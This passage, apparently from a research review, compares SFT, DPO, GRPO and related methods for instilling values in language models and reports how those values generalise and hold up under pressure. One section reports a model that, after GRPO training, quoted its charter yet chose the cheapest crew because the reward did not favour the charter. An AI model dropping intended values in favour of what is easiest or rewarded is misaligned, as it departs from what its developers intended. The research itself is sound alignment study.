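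Real algorithms reuse samples and limit the size of updates, so the equivalence is only approximate. It also doesn't apply to DPO on stored pairs, where the rejected answer changes the direction of training. But it suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving old behaviour could come from training on the model's own text rather than on bad examples. The TruthfulQA results of Zhu and colleagues also suggest this, since self-distillation on the model's own answers did better than SFT.

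Smaller updates may also explain part of the advantage. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a form of SFT that limits how much the model changes at each step. Models trained this way on the preferred answers from an alignment dataset, without rejected or newly generated answers, lost less ability on unrelated tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, than models trained with ordinary SFT.

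In preference training, the source of the answers seems to affect DPO more than PPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a mismatch between the training data and the model harms DPO disproportionately, and that sampling new answers from the model during training reduces the harm.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows how the harm can develop. It compares models trained with DPO and GRPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO moved the model further from its starting point, the model kept getting better at ranking stored pairs it had not seen. But its own answers, judged by how often they beat the original model's, improved at first and then got worse. With GRPO, reward and answer quality rose together throughout the range tested.

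Early in training, though, DPO produced better answers than GRPO for the same KL divergence from the original model. A model can therefore learn efficiently from stored pairs at first. Later, it writes answers unlike any in the pairs, and ranking the old answers correctly becomes a weaker guide to the quality of the new ones. A draft becomes outdated in the same way once the model stops making the draft's mistake.

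A model doesn't learn which value its developers intended from its own answers. Baines and colleagues repeated their ambiguous crew assignments with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using either SFT or GRPO, in which the model learns from its own answers. After SFT, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After GRPO without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the models slightly favoured the cheapest crew.

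When the model reasoned in writing, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the benefit of the documents. The model often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then picked the cheapest crew. Following the charter and minimizing price earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor the charter. The model may have settled on price because comparing prices is easier than applying several rules in order.

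### Comparing SFT and DPO value by value

Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing SFT with DPO across many values. For each of 49 values, they trained separate copies of four base models with each method. DPO used 4,000 preference pairs per value. SFT used model-written answers to up to 5,000 synthetic prompts, keeping only answers that reflected the value. Both methods consistently moved the models towards the value they were trained on.

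The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45, where the highest possible correlation was about 0.89). Two principles that sound alike may therefore have quite different effects on a model's behaviour.

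SFT and DPO had similar effects on how the models internally relate values to each other. Within each base model, the pattern of similarities between values after SFT correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with the pattern after DPO. This suggests that pretraining influences which values belong together more than the choice between SFT and DPO does.

The map also helped predict how well values withstand pressure. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a message that violated those values into the conversation, presented as the model's own. Models were more likely to return to their values afterwards if the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43.

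None of this shows whether SFT or DPO makes values carry over further. The SFT and DPO models were trained on different prompts and answers, and the DPO models had an extra round of neutral SFT first. Bhatia and colleagues used the same pairs for PPO, DPO and SimPO, but did not run SFT on the preferred answers alone. Kutasov and colleagues tested behaviour far from the training data, but without training a model on preference pairs for comparison.

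A direct test would use one set of prompts, drafts, critiques and revised answers. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the revised answers alone, another on the reviser's probabilities, a third on draft-and-revision pairs and a fourth on the critiques, with a suitable learning rate for each. They would then compare how the copies behave in situations unlike the training prompts. No known experiment has made this comparison for values.
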